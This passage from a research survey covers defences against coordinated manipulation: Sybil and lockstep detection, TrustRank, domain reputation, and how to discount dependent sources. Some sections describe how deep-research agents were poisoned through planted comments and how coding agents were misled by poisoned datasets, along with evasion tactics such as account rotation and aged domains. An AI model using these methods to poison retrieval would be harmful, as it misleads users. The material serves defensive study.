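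The researchers simulated attacks on real networks, with a quarter of honest users willing to accept fakes. On the Facebook network, testing 1% of the honest users improved all three detectors. Reducing the weight of suspicious links helped only in some cases, perhaps because only about 20% of those links led to fakes. The researchers also assumed that each user accepts either every fake or none. Real people are less consistent, and if a "resistant" user accepted even one fake, the method would put that fake on the honest list, along with any others it reached through that account.

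### Accounts that keep turning up together

Many platforms have no friendships, but nearly all let users act on objects, such as by liking pages, reviewing products, or starring projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. A defender can link accounts to these objects, as in the coordination networks described earlier. An operator who sells likes or reviews will often use the same accounts for one customer after another, which creates a dense block of links in the network. Researchers call this lockstep behaviour.

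Two well-known detectors that came out of work with Facebook use time as well as links. CopyCatch (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looks for groups of accounts that liked the same pages at around the same times. SynchroTrap (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) clusters accounts whose actions match over a sustained period.

Repeated overlap is strong evidence because it is unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose a million accounts each star ten projects picked at random from 100,000. Of the 500 billion pairs of accounts, only about 43 would have three projects in common. But real users favor popular projects, so here too a detector has to give those projects less weight.

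Stars are worth faking because developers use them to choose between software packages. A coding agent searching for a package may also see star counts, so bought stars could help a malicious package get into a program whether a person or an agent chooses it.

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, tested a simple lockstep score that ignores timing. The score counts the products an account shares with each other account, leaving out the first shared product in each pair, and adds up the counts. They planted artificial accounts in historical Amazon reviews. When these accounts worked in fixed teams, the score separated them perfectly from the comparison accounts. When both groups had the same pattern of shared products, the score could not tell them apart. An operator can make the score less effective by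 rotating accounts so that any two rarely review more than one product in common, which is easier with a large pool of accounts.

### Checking the result before the accounts

Rotating accounts doesn't hide the effect of an attack, because fake reviews have to change a product's ratings to sell it. Guo and colleagues' main proposed method starts with this change and analyzes the accounts only afterwards.

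For each block of reviews, the program receives a histogram of the ratings, the number of ratings, the number of bins in the histogram, and a reference histogram from the product's past. It doesn't see who wrote the reviews. It then works in three steps:

1. It measures how far the new histogram is from the reference. The main measure, called Wasserstein-1, is the smallest average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one histogram into the other.
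2. It subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce on average, because 30 honest ratings will almost never match the reference exactly. The result can be positive or negative.
3. It fixes this number as the evidence for the block, then adds it to the score of every account that posted there, once per review.

For an honest account, positive and negative blocks should roughly cancel out. An account that keeps appearing where ratings are distorted builds up a high score, even if it is no more active than other accounts.

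The method has two guarantees. If the reference is correct and nobody manipulates the ratings, the evidence averages zero. If fake accounts consistently encounter more distortion than equally active honest ones, the chance that a fake account scores no higher than an honest one shrinks exponentially as blocks accumulate. The second guarantee doesn't apply to a campaign that never stops. In a simulation of such a campaign, honest accounts encountered as much distortion as fake ones, and the AUC was 0.507, about chance.

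In the Amazon experiment, the researchers took blocks of 30 reviews from 2,000 products and changed six of the lower ratings in each block to five stars. They kept these changes fixed and varied only how many products each planted account reviewed.

| Products reviewed per planted account | AUC of the evidence score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 0.797 |

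Counting each account's reviews did far better, with an AUC of at least 0.998 with two or more products. The planted accounts were unusually active in the affected blocks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the new signal. The researchers therefore gave each planted account a twin with identical activity in an unaltered copy of the data. Counting reviews then gave no information, and the evidence score reached 0.744 at eight products per account. In another version, the changed ratings moved towards the extremes but kept the same average, so a check of average ratings would have found nothing. The evidence score reached 0.909.

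A real defender has no unaltered copy to compare with, and ratings also change for innocent reasons. In later blocks that the researchers had not altered, the evidence averaged 0.104 instead of close to zero. The planted attack added 0.076 on average, so ordinary drift was larger than the attack. When the researchers ranked the planted accounts among about 1.68 million real ones, an investigator would have had to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones. Ranking by number of reviews would have required checking 907.

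A weak attack could make fake accounts look less suspicious than honest ones. In a test with only three changed ratings per block, the AUC was 0.182 because the extra five-star ratings, on average, moved the products' ratings closer to their past distribution.

The surest way to avoid the method is to use each account once. In the first row of the table, where the attacker does this, the method performs exactly at chance, even though the ratings are just as distorted as in the other rows. A defender would still know that something had happened to the product, but not who did it. This requires a new account for every review, and Guo and colleagues exclude attackers who can get accounts almost for free.

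A document store could use the same approach by tracking what share of the documents retrieved for a group of questions supports each answer. When the share shifts, it could check which uploaders keep appearing. But someone or something would have to read each document to tell which answer it supports. A content-blind version could track something simpler, such as the share of retrieved documents that come from new uploaders. Neither version would work in a data void, where there is no past distribution to compare against. Guo and colleagues recommend giving no score in such cases.

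### Coordination among AI agents

Posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, are AI inputs because other agents read and answer them. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 30 days of Moltbook activity from late January 2026, with a dataset of 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments.

Researchers studying Moltbook defined a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes. They found 5,479 such episodes on posts, which lasted about four minutes and involved nine agents on average. Posts with an episode received 506% more engagement in their first five days than similar posts without one, and appeared 243% more often in the feed snapshots the researchers collected.

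The researchers call these results associations, and the figures don't show that coordination made the posts popular. Five agents reacting within ten minutes is itself engagement, so the definition will tend to select popular posts. The researchers also used Moltbook's spam flags to help label coordinated activity, and didn't have people check the labels.

Links between the agents were hard to interpret too. When the researchers linked agents that had taken part in the same episode, 97% of the agents in the resulting network formed one connected group. A defender can't isolate an operator within such a group without keeping only the strongest links. Even those may be misleading, since very active agents will often take part in the same episodes by chance.

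An ownership record gave much clearer evidence. Moltbook lets a person claim an agent through an X account, and one X account was linked to 2,328 agents, about a fifth of the total. No other account had more than four. The account with 2,328 agents belonged to Moltbook's creator, who had made many agents to maintain and test the platform, so the largest group of identities under one operator had an innocent explanation. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded activity linked to the platform, the increase in engagement fell from 506% to 365%, and the increase in feed appearances fell from 243% to 105%.

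### Websites don't have friends

A hyperlink is the closest equivalent to a friendship between websites, but only the linking site has to consent, so a planted site can link to the BBC. The links that matter are those from honest sites to planted ones, which correspond to attack edges. Search engines have spread trust along hyperlinks in much the same way that SybilLimit's walks spread it among friends.

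Attackers can get these links without persuading an honest site's owner, since anyone can add one to a Wikipedia page. The Dark Sourcery fraudsters didn't need links, because they posted directly on trusted sites.

The signals that worked best on Renren and Facebook depend on honest users' refusals, which a web crawl doesn't record. If a hundred editors ignore an email asking them to link to a new site, the crawl contains no trace of it. A wiki or forum does have similar records, such as how often editors revert a newcomer's changes and which experienced members reply to newcomers. A document store could record which uploads its reviewers reject.

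Lockstep detection carries over best because it needs only sites and something they share, such as the sources that the Pravda sites copied or the phone numbers in Dark Sourcery. An obscure Telegram channel that the same thirty sites keep copying would be good evidence, but a news agency such as TASS or Reuters would not, since thousands of honest newspapers copy it too.

Using every identity only once also defeats this method, because the sites then share just one object. New domain names are cheap, but getting them to appear in search results may take more effort. The pages that Guerra and colleagues planted did far better on an old domain than on a new site that search engines had to find on their own. An attacker who wants effective disposable sites may therefore have to buy or age a new set of domains for every target.

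## How far can a source's reputation be trusted?

Old domains are worth buying because search engines, and the AI systems that use them, use a site's history to predict how reliable it will be. A defender can estimate a site's reputation from the sites that link to it, its registration and hosting records, or published ratings. These estimates are fairly good for well-known sites and poor for new or obscure ones. If anyone can post on a site, its reputation doesn't show whether the writer of a particular text can be trusted.

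### Why spammers built link farms

PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original ranking, scores a page by the links it receives. Each page's score is multiplied by a damping factor, usually 0.85, and divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives a small fixed score, regardless of who made it.

Spammers exploited the fixed score with link farms, groups of pages that exist only to promote a target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, calculated the target's score in the most effective kind of farm:

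[*c*λ + (1 − *c*)(*ck* + 1)/*N*] / (1 − *c*²)

Here *c* is the damping factor, *k* is the number of other pages in the farm, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and λ is the score from links outside the farm. With *c* at 0.85, each extra page adds about 0.46/*N* to the target's score. An average page scores about 1/*N*, so 1,000 worthless pages can lift the target to about 460 times the average without any links from outside the farm.

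### Trust from 178 hand-checked sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving the fixed score only to "seed" sites that a person has checked. Trust then spreads from the seeds along links, on the assumption that good sites rarely link to bad ones. The trust score of a site *p* is:

*t*(*p*) = *a* × [sum of *t*(*q*)/out(*q*) over all sites *q* that link to *p*] + (1 − *a*) × *d*(*p*)

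The decay factor *a* is again 0.85, and out(*q*) is the number of sites that *q* links to. The term *d*(*p*) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if *p* is a seed, and zero otherwise. Trust therefore shrinks by 15% at each step. It is also split among a site's links, because people who link to hundreds of sites probably check each one less carefully.

The researchers tested this on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites whose links lead to much of the web. Many of the top sites were spammers' copies of a large web directory, so the researchers took the top 25,000 and dropped those that no major directory listed, leaving about 7,900. Gyöngyi examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable organisation such as a government body, university or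 company.

He also judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites, of which 613 were good, 135 were spam and 252 were unusable. The researchers ranked all the sites and divided them into 20 groups, with 86 sites in the top group and 665 in the next. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

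Lower in the ranking, TrustRank was much less effective at separating good sites from spam. Of the sample sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Another 13.2 million sites had no incoming links, so they all scored zero. The method is good at picking out well-connected honest sites, but it can't tell an obscure honest site from an obscure spam site.

### What a trusted link is worth

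TrustRank also limits what a link farm can gain. Suppose a farm contains no seeds and has one link from outside. Let *x* be the trust that this link carries (the linking site's trust divided by its number of links), and let *S* be the farm's total trust.

The farm's trust can come from only two places. The outside link supplies *x*, and the farm's own links pass around at most *S*. The decay factor reduces both, so:

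*S* ≤ *a*(*x* + *S*), and therefore *S* ≤ *ax*/(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.85, the farm's total is at most about 5.7*x*. This limit is the same for ten pages as for ten million, because the formula doesn't include the number of pages. No single page can get more than about 3.1*x*, which is the link-farm formula's result without the fixed score. If the linking site has 20 links, the whole farm can collect at most 28% of that site's trust.

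Joining farms together doesn't raise the limit either, since the same argument applies to the combined farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compared three ways of connecting two farms under ordinary PageRank and found that the choice affected how the score was distributed but not the total.

Under PageRank, spammers could make up for missing links by adding pages. About seven extra link-farm pages helped the target as much as a link that carried an average page's entire score. Under TrustRank, extra pages don't help, much as SybilLimit limits fake accounts according to how many friendships they have with real users. The attacker has to get links from trusted sites or publish on those sites directly, so the defense is only as strong as the trusted sites' control over what appears on them.

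### What hosting records give away

Search companies also looked for spam in the properties of hosts, the named machines that serve web pages. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork examined a range of these properties and found that pages with extreme values were very likely to be spam. By comparison, they judged 8.1% and 6.9% of the pages in random samples from two large crawls to be spam, according to *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a blog summary of the work.

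One of these properties was the length of the host name, because spammers' software packed search terms into it. Spirin and Han, in *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, report that 80 of the 100 longest names belonged to adult sites and 11 to sites about credit. Another property was how much a host's pages changed from week to week, because some spam pages changed completely each time they loaded. The survey gives a detection rate of 97.2% for the most volatile spam hosts using this property alone.

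The researchers also looked for operators who made one machine look like many. The owner of a domain can create any number of host names within it and point them all at the same address. In *Content evaluation*, a Microsoft patent application, Manasse, Fetterly and Najork (2006) describe how to detect this with a "host-machine ratio", which is the number of host names a page links to divided by the number of machines behind them. A page that links to 200 names on two machines has a ratio of 100, so its apparent endorsements of 200 sites are probably one operator promoting itself. They acknowledge that honest community sites can also have thousands of names at one address. An operator can lower the ratio by renting more addresses, or by using a large hosting company where thousands of unrelated customers share them.

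### A classifier that struggled on live data

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, tried to recognise disinformation sites before the sites published anything. They trained a classifier on 551 disinformation sites, 553 genuine news sites and 555 other sites, using 33 features of each site's domain, security certificate and hosting, but not the content of its articles.

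On this balanced dataset, the classifier distinguished disinformation sites from the rest with an AUC of 0.95. Domain features contributed most to its performance, and certificate features contributed little. The researchers then ran it for five days on 1.3 million sites that appeared in new registrations, new certificates and social media posts. They checked 100 of the sites it labelled as disinformation, and only five of those labels were correct.

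The main reason is probably that disinformation sites are rare among all websites. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise dead sites, because all the news sites in its training data were still active, compared with about 34% of the disinformation sites.

Hounsel and colleagues still considered the precision good enough for use, because a person can discard a false alarm quickly. Their small trial found two disinformation sites that nobody had reported. A platform that investigates suspicious sites may accept having a reviewer check 20 sites to find one disinformation site. But a training pipeline that automatically deleted every flagged site would mostly delete innocent ones.

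They also considered what it would cost an operator to change each feature:

| Feature | Importance rank out of 33 | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| News word in the domain name | 1 | The site may look less credible to readers |
| Network that hosts the site | 5 | A more expensive hosting company |
| Expired certificate | 10 | A renewal |
| WordPress theme | 15 | Almost nothing |
| Time between registration and expiry | 22 | Years of planning, or the price of an old domain |
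| Novelty ending such as .news or .xyz | 29 | A more expensive domain |

The researchers describe the time between registration and expiry as one of the most predictive features, but it is 22nd in their own ranking. Several overlapping features measure a domain's age, so the importance may be split among them. Even so, the classifier relied heavily on features that are easy to change. If a retrieval system selects pages by their text, a site built for AI systems might not need a newspaper-like name.

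### Newer maps of unreliable news sites

Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, predicted the reliability of news sites from data about links, without reading the articles. They bought 24 measurements per site from Ahrefs, a company that sells such data to marketers. Their classifier scored an F1 of 0.96 on a benchmark of 137 sites. Individual signals were much weaker. For example, the share of a site's links that came from American university domains correlated with reliability at only 0.09.

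The researchers also used links to find unreliable sites that were not on any existing list. They identified sites that appeared to take part in link schemes, then checked which news sites those sites linked to. This makes buying links riskier, because a seller's links connect all of its customers. But a site can't stop others from linking to it, so someone could use a link scheme to make an honest rival look suspicious.

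*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger monthly maps, built from Common Crawl, with 45 to 51 million domains and over a billion links. The researchers trained models to predict experts' credibility scores for 11,520 news domains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their best model was off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. That model also used the text of the pages, so the improvement isn't evidence for links alone.

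In a second task, the best model classified domains as credible or not with 85% accuracy, up from 56%. This result probably shows more about phishing than about propaganda, because 649,825 of the 662,575 labelled domains came from phishing datasets and only 4,818 from misinformation datasets.

### How reputation enters AI systems

Developers who filter a web crawl often begin by dropping every page from domains on a blocklist. This takes little computation and is precise, but lists go out of date. Carragher and colleagues checked unmaintained lists of unreliable sites from 2017 to 2019 and found that over half the domains were dead. One site, YourNewsWire, had changed its name to NewsPunch in 2019. An old list will miss such a site under its new name and may block an innocent buyer of the old domain.

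Reputation also affects what a developer has to filter. Common Crawl uses a link-based measure called harmonic centrality to help decide how much of each domain to crawl. A domain gets one point for every domain that links to it directly, half a point for every domain two links away, a third of a point for every domain three links away, and so on. A thousand farm domains that link to a new site therefore give it 1,000 points. If a million domains link to a popular site, one link from that site gives the new site about 500,000 points. Extra farm domains raise a site's score under this measure, unlike under TrustRank, but a single link from a popular site can raise it far more.

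A RAG system can weight each retrieved document by the reliability of its source. RAND lists several measures for this but reports no results. In the standard theory, where a question has two possible answers and sources make independent errors, the best weight for a source that is right with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A newspaper that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and a site that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so eight such sites together outweigh the newspaper.

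The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a site with no record. If the system assumes that unknown sites are right 60% of the time, an operator can add sites until theirs outweigh the rest, just as spammers added pages under PageRank. If it assumes 50%, unknown sites have no weight, so adding more doesn't help an attacker, but honest newcomers don't count either. A compromise is to limit the combined weight of all unknown sites, however many there are. This would protect answers to questions that established sources have covered. In a data void, there may be only unknown sources, so the system must use them or decline to answer.

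In one of Karunanidhi's tests, penalizing untrusted channels helped, but in another it excluded the correct answers.

### Buying somebody else's good name

An attacker without a reputation can acquire one. Spirin and Han describe spammers who bought expired domains because search engines were slow to notice the change of owner and meanwhile ranked the new site on the old one's links. Carlini and colleagues used the same weakness to show how an attacker could poison image datasets. It may also partly explain why Guerra and colleagues' old domain worked so well in Gemini and Sonar Pro.

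A defender can look for a domain whose current registration is more recent than its earliest archived page, and ignore any links from before the registration lapsed. An attacker can avoid this trace by buying the domain before it lapses, but then has to pay a price the owner accepts. A sudden change of server, page template and outgoing links would still be suspicious. Honest buyers and redesigned websites leave the same traces, so it is sensible to reset the site's reputation to "unknown" and let it build up again.

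Paid placement is harder to detect because the trusted site stays under the same owner. A company can buy a sponsored article or distribute a press release through sites that publish anything for a fee. The Chinese state broadcaster's press release reached Llama's training data this way, through the Glassbridge sites. Web standards let publishers mark paid links in the page code, where a program can find them without reading the article, but a publisher who sells links secretly has no reason to mark them.

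Attackers can also break into a reputable site. Spirin and Han mention a website for prospective computer science students that spammers filled with links to pornography in 2006. But it is usually easiest for attackers to use a site that lets anyone post. Gyöngyi and colleagues excluded 22 sites that hosted personal pages from their sample because too many different people wrote the pages for a single rating to make sense. Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub have the same problem today, and AI systems use all three heavily.

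### Planted comments in research reports

Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many web searches on a question and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that different searches often lead to the same few pages. An attacker may therefore be able to manipulate an agent with a single page, even though they can't predict its searches.

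In one test, three open-source agents received 176 questions on 11 topics, such as investments and restaurants. Pages that users can write or edit made up 17% to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research. On one topic, one of the open-source agents retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions.

The researchers tested an attack without posting anything online by altering search results before the agents received them. In the simplest version, they added as few as 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page. The agents received the altered snippet in 57% to 76% of runs. According to the paper's introduction, 38% to 51% of those runs produced a report that mentioned the invented name, which would be roughly 22% to 39% of all runs. But according to the abstract,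 38% to 51% is the share of all reports that cited the planted text. Altering several pages raised the rate to between 42% and 62%.

In another version, the agents received whole Reddit threads in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the words, and the mention rate was still 30% to 53%. When asked 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, the agents recommended a non-existent compound 10% of the time. The researchers could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's commercial agents without planting text on the live web, so the success rates apply only to the open-source agents.

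The attack works because the search engine ranks a thread by its site and earlier discussion, so a new comment benefits from that ranking immediately. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because ordinary people's experiences are the best evidence for many questions about products or places. Simple anomaly detection on the retrieved text and the finished reports was unreliable.

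A better content-blind check would rate the comment separately from the page. The platform records when the comment was posted, the account's age and how moderators have treated its earlier posts. Search snippets usually omit this information, so the platform would have to supply it to the agent. The attacker would then have to age an account or buy an old one, and the account would lose its value once moderators linked it to the campaign. After early publicity about the study, a subreddit on medical supplements recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation practices.

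### Poisoned datasets in public repositories

AI agents that do scientific research also take data from open platforms. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether a manipulated dataset could change an agent's conclusions. They copied real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered both the data and their descriptions. For each topic, they made one version that contradicted the real finding and another that exaggerated it.

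The researchers put the altered datasets on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, in private repositories that looked public to the agents. They then asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research each topic, without mentioning any dataset. In a further 450 runs, they compared undefended agents with agents given one of two defences. The first was a system prompt that described a careful, sceptical scientist, and the second added an audit of where the data came from.

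| Condition | Runs | Agent retrieved or used the poisoned data | Poisoned conclusion with no warning | Agent detected the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, first experiment | 450 | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Sceptical scientist | 150 | 81% | 17% | 31% |
| Sceptical scientist and audit | 150 | 40% | 0% | 77% |

In the first experiment, the rate of poisoned conclusions was 62% for Gemini, 55% for Claude and 31% for Codex. Contradicting the real finding worked about as well as exaggerating it. Some agents even criticised the methods behind the genuine dataset and accepted the fake one. More critical instructions from the user lowered the attack's success rate, but the agents didn't get better at spotting manipulation. The researchers conclude that these instructions mainly changed which datasets the agents retrieved.

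The audit's result is impressive, although zero in 150 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Gyevnár and colleagues call it a provenance audit, but much of its success came from examining the data, so the study is better evidence for checking data than for checking reputations. The audit had five parts: looking for papers that cited the dataset, checking social markers such as upvotes and downloads, testing for statistical anomalies, comparing the data with related datasets, and warning the agent about poisoning. The best predictors of a high-risk verdict were disagreement with other datasets and simple anomalies such as impossible values.

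The attackers in this experiment also made no effort to build a reputation, such as by publishing supporting papers, and the agents still used their data most of the time. An attacker could pass a popularity check by buying downloads or stars, as happens on GitHub. Making false numbers agree with every related dataset would be harder, because the closer the agreement, the less the false numbers can change the conclusion.

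### Publishers with no record

Most reputation measures treat a publisher with no record much like one with a bad record. In the AltaVista data, 43% of sites had no incoming links and therefore no trust. Carragher and colleagues dropped news sites with fewer than 10,000 incoming links because they considered such sites unlikely to be influential and often dead. By their own figures, this removed at least 447 working sites. The cut-off is reasonable for a study of influential news sites, but a developer who used it would lose many local papers and specialist publications.

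Judging sites by their hosting is also unfair to publishers with little money. Hounsel and colleagues found that disinformation sites more often used cheap registrars, mass-market hosting companies and new domain endings. A volunteer-run newsroom that opened last month would probably make the same choices. Judging pages by the average for their group has a similar problem. Spirin and Han cite a study in which 70% of pages on .biz domains were spam, so a filter that blocked the ending would also remove the other 30%. In the same study, 25% of French pages and 22% of German pages were classed as spam, compared with 13.8% of English ones. A filter that used these rates would give an honest French publisher a higher spam score than an honest English one.

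Bias can also enter through the people who choose the trusted sites. Gyöngyi could not judge 43 sites in his sample, mainly East Asian ones, because he had no English translation. Trusted sites also had to appear in a major web directory, which probably favoured countries and languages that the directories covered well. *Topical TrustRank* addresses part of this problem by grouping the trusted sites by subject and calculating trust separately for each subject. It reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with the original method.

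A developer could do the same for languages by choosing a separate set of seeds for each major one. Gyöngyi's manual checks covered more than 2,000 sites and took him weeks, so this is practical for a company that employs people who can read those languages. Separate seeds still wouldn't help an honest site that nobody has linked to yet.

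## When does agreement between sources count as evidence?

A site without a reputation becomes more believable when other sources confirm its claims, provided the sources didn't all get their information from the same place. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of three analysts who predict that a company will default on its debts. One has read its audited accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but all worked from one credit-rating report.

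A program that counts votes would treat the two groups alike. But a mistake in the accounts would mislead only one analyst in the first group, while a mistake in the rating report would mislead everyone in the second.

False information can spread across sources without any attacker. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention two examples, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. An operator who plants one claim on fifty pages creates the same problem deliberately.

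### Reports that add no information

Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question to what the system already has. In symbols:

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

Here Θ is the unknown fact, *R* is the set of reports the system already has, and *Z* is the new report. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *Z* would reduce uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows *R*.

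The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the report or how it is worded. An honest translation of an article that the system already holds is an epistemic Sybil. If one person runs fifty accounts that each post a reading from a different thermometer, the accounts are Sybils in the ordinary sense, but their reports are not epistemic Sybils, because each reading adds information.

Reports that derive only from one piece of evidence can't together contain more information about a fact than that evidence does. Bara calls this the no-minting principle, and it follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the Pravda network's software only copied and translated one Telegram channel's posts, someone who read all the resulting articles would learn no more about the war than someone who read the channel.

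Under this principle, a system can still keep several reports from the same source, because a second summary of a long document may include something useful that the first left out.

### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. Both say yes to a question for which yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the second source copied the first, the probability that the answer is yes is still 70%. If they worked independently, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%.

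The system receives the same two reports in both cases, so a rule that looks only at the reports must give the same probability in both. That probability will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them, even though the example assumes the rule is given the sources' accuracy. Bara proved that some error is unavoidable for any source accuracy between 50% and 100%, and that its size depends on the accuracy.

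The theorem rules out a method that always works, but similar wording can still be a useful clue. Bara tested how misleading one such clue could be, using a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four original sources instead of one changed it by 0.040, which was indistinguishable from zero. Both styles were artificial and designed to stress the program, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary rewording would cause the same error.

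### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara also measured the effect of mistaking copies for independent evidence, in experiments that used more than 20,000 calls to a language model. A small model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. The memos didn't state the total, so the model had to calculate it from three figures. The memos also contained random errors, so even a model that read them perfectly would usually get the true revenue wrong.

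For each of 300 companies, the model read the same memo up to 32 times. A naive program combined the resulting revenue estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94.0% of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3% of the time with 32.

By Bara's figures, the average of 32 reports had a typical error only about 10% smaller than that of a single report. If the reports had been independent, the error would have been about 82% smaller.

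A second program knew which reports came from the same memo, and had estimates from separate data of how large the memo errors and reading errors usually were. Its coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940. Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them:

| Memos behind the 16 reports | Coverage, naive program | Coverage, program that knew the ancestry |
|---|---|---|
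| 1 | 0.400 | 0.860 |
| 16 | 0.927 | 0.927 |

When each report had a separate memo, the naive assumption of independence was correct and the two programs did equally well. The error therefore came from treating dependent reports as independent, not from the number of reports alone.

### What ancestry leaves open

The second program's coverage still fell short of 95%, mainly because it treated errors in separate readings as independent. The model tended to misread a memo the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.719 between its reading errors. When Bara allowed for this, coverage rose to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara chose to test this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated its parameters on companies outside the evaluation.

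This matters for the web because many sites now use the same few language models to write or summarise articles. Two honest editors could start from different documents and still publish the same mistake, while a record of their sources would show two separate origins.

Sources with separate origins may still not be independent. Two datasets may sample the same population, or two articles may rely on a source that neither names. Tracing a claim to its origin also doesn't show whether the original evidence is true. A system that traced thousands of pages to TASS could count them as one source, but it would still have to decide whether to believe TASS.

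The most serious gap is that an attacker can invent origins. Ten planted pages could each describe a different fictitious experiment. A provenance record would then show ten evidence roots, unless something outside the pages, such as a laboratory's signature, limited who could create a root. Publishers can also hide shared origins, and Bara leaves open how to make honest disclosure worthwhile.

### How much are ten dependent reports worth?

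Reports with a common origin usually fall somewhere between exact copies and independent evidence. If *m* equally reliable reports have errors with a correlation of *r*, they are worth this many independent reports:

*m* / (1 + *r*(*m* − 1))

In Bara's basic model, *r* is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source. Ten reports count as ten independent ones when *r* is 0, about 2.7 when it is 0.3, and about 1.1 when it is 0.9.

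| Correlation *r* | 2 reports | 10 reports | 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many reports there are, they can never be worth more than 1/*r* independent ones, so even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of having more reports. In the memo experiment, counting only the memo's own errors gives an *r* of 0.33, which would make 32 readings worth 2.8 independent reports. Including the model's repeated misreadings raises *r* to about 0.81 and reduces that figure to 1.2.

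A system shouldn't apply one discount to everything it retrieves, because that would also penalise sources with nothing in common. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes grouping sources into blocks with a shared origin, such as the same author or parent document, and applying the discount within each block. Suppose a system retrieves ten planted pages and two unrelated honest pages that contradict them. If it puts the planted pages in one block with *r* at 0.9, they count as 1.1 sources, and the honest pages outweigh them with 2. If the attacker makes the planted pages look like two unrelated blocks of five, they count as 2.2 and narrowly outweigh the honest pages. Under this rule, an attacker gains far more by faking a second origin than by adding pages to a block, which barely raises the count.

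Wu presents the discount as a rule of thumb and tested neither the value of *r* nor the way of forming blocks. Bara showed that the formula is exact if all errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. Planted lies don't meet those conditions, so the formula gives only a rough guide for them.

A source's silence about a claim can be evidence against it. Wu gives an example in which a claim has a prior probability of 20%, and each source reports it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If two of three sources report the claim, its probability is about 39%. If two of six do, it is about 0.1%. Silence counts against a claim only if the source would be expected to mention it, so a page that a search engine didn't retrieve isn't evidence against the claim.

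### Finding copiers by their mistakes

A defender rarely knows *r* and has to estimate it. The most direct evidence is a stated source, such as the links at the bottom of the French Pravda site's articles. If no source is stated, the defender can look at how the sources behaved on other questions.

Database researchers worked on this problem well before chatbots. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava observed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two good reference works will agree that Paris is the capital of France even if neither copied the other, but if both give the same wrong middle name for a minor poet, one probably copied the other or both copied a third source.

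Their method starts with the odds that two sources are dependent, then multiplies those odds for each item that both sources cover. With the settings they used for a test on bookshops, the formula gives these multipliers:

| What the two sources do on one item | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| Give the same correct answer | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Give the same wrong answer | Multiplied by about 400 |
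| Give different answers | Multiplied by 0.2 |

Under these settings, a fifth of answers are wrong, each item has 100 possible wrong answers, a copier copies 80% of its entries, and the initial probability of dependence is 20%. If two shops give the same correct answer for nine books and different answers for a tenth, the probability of dependence is still only about 21%. If one of the nine shared answers is wrong, it rises to about 99%.

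The program then reduces the vote of each source that probably copied. For example, if three sources give the same answer and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, together they count as 2.08 votes.

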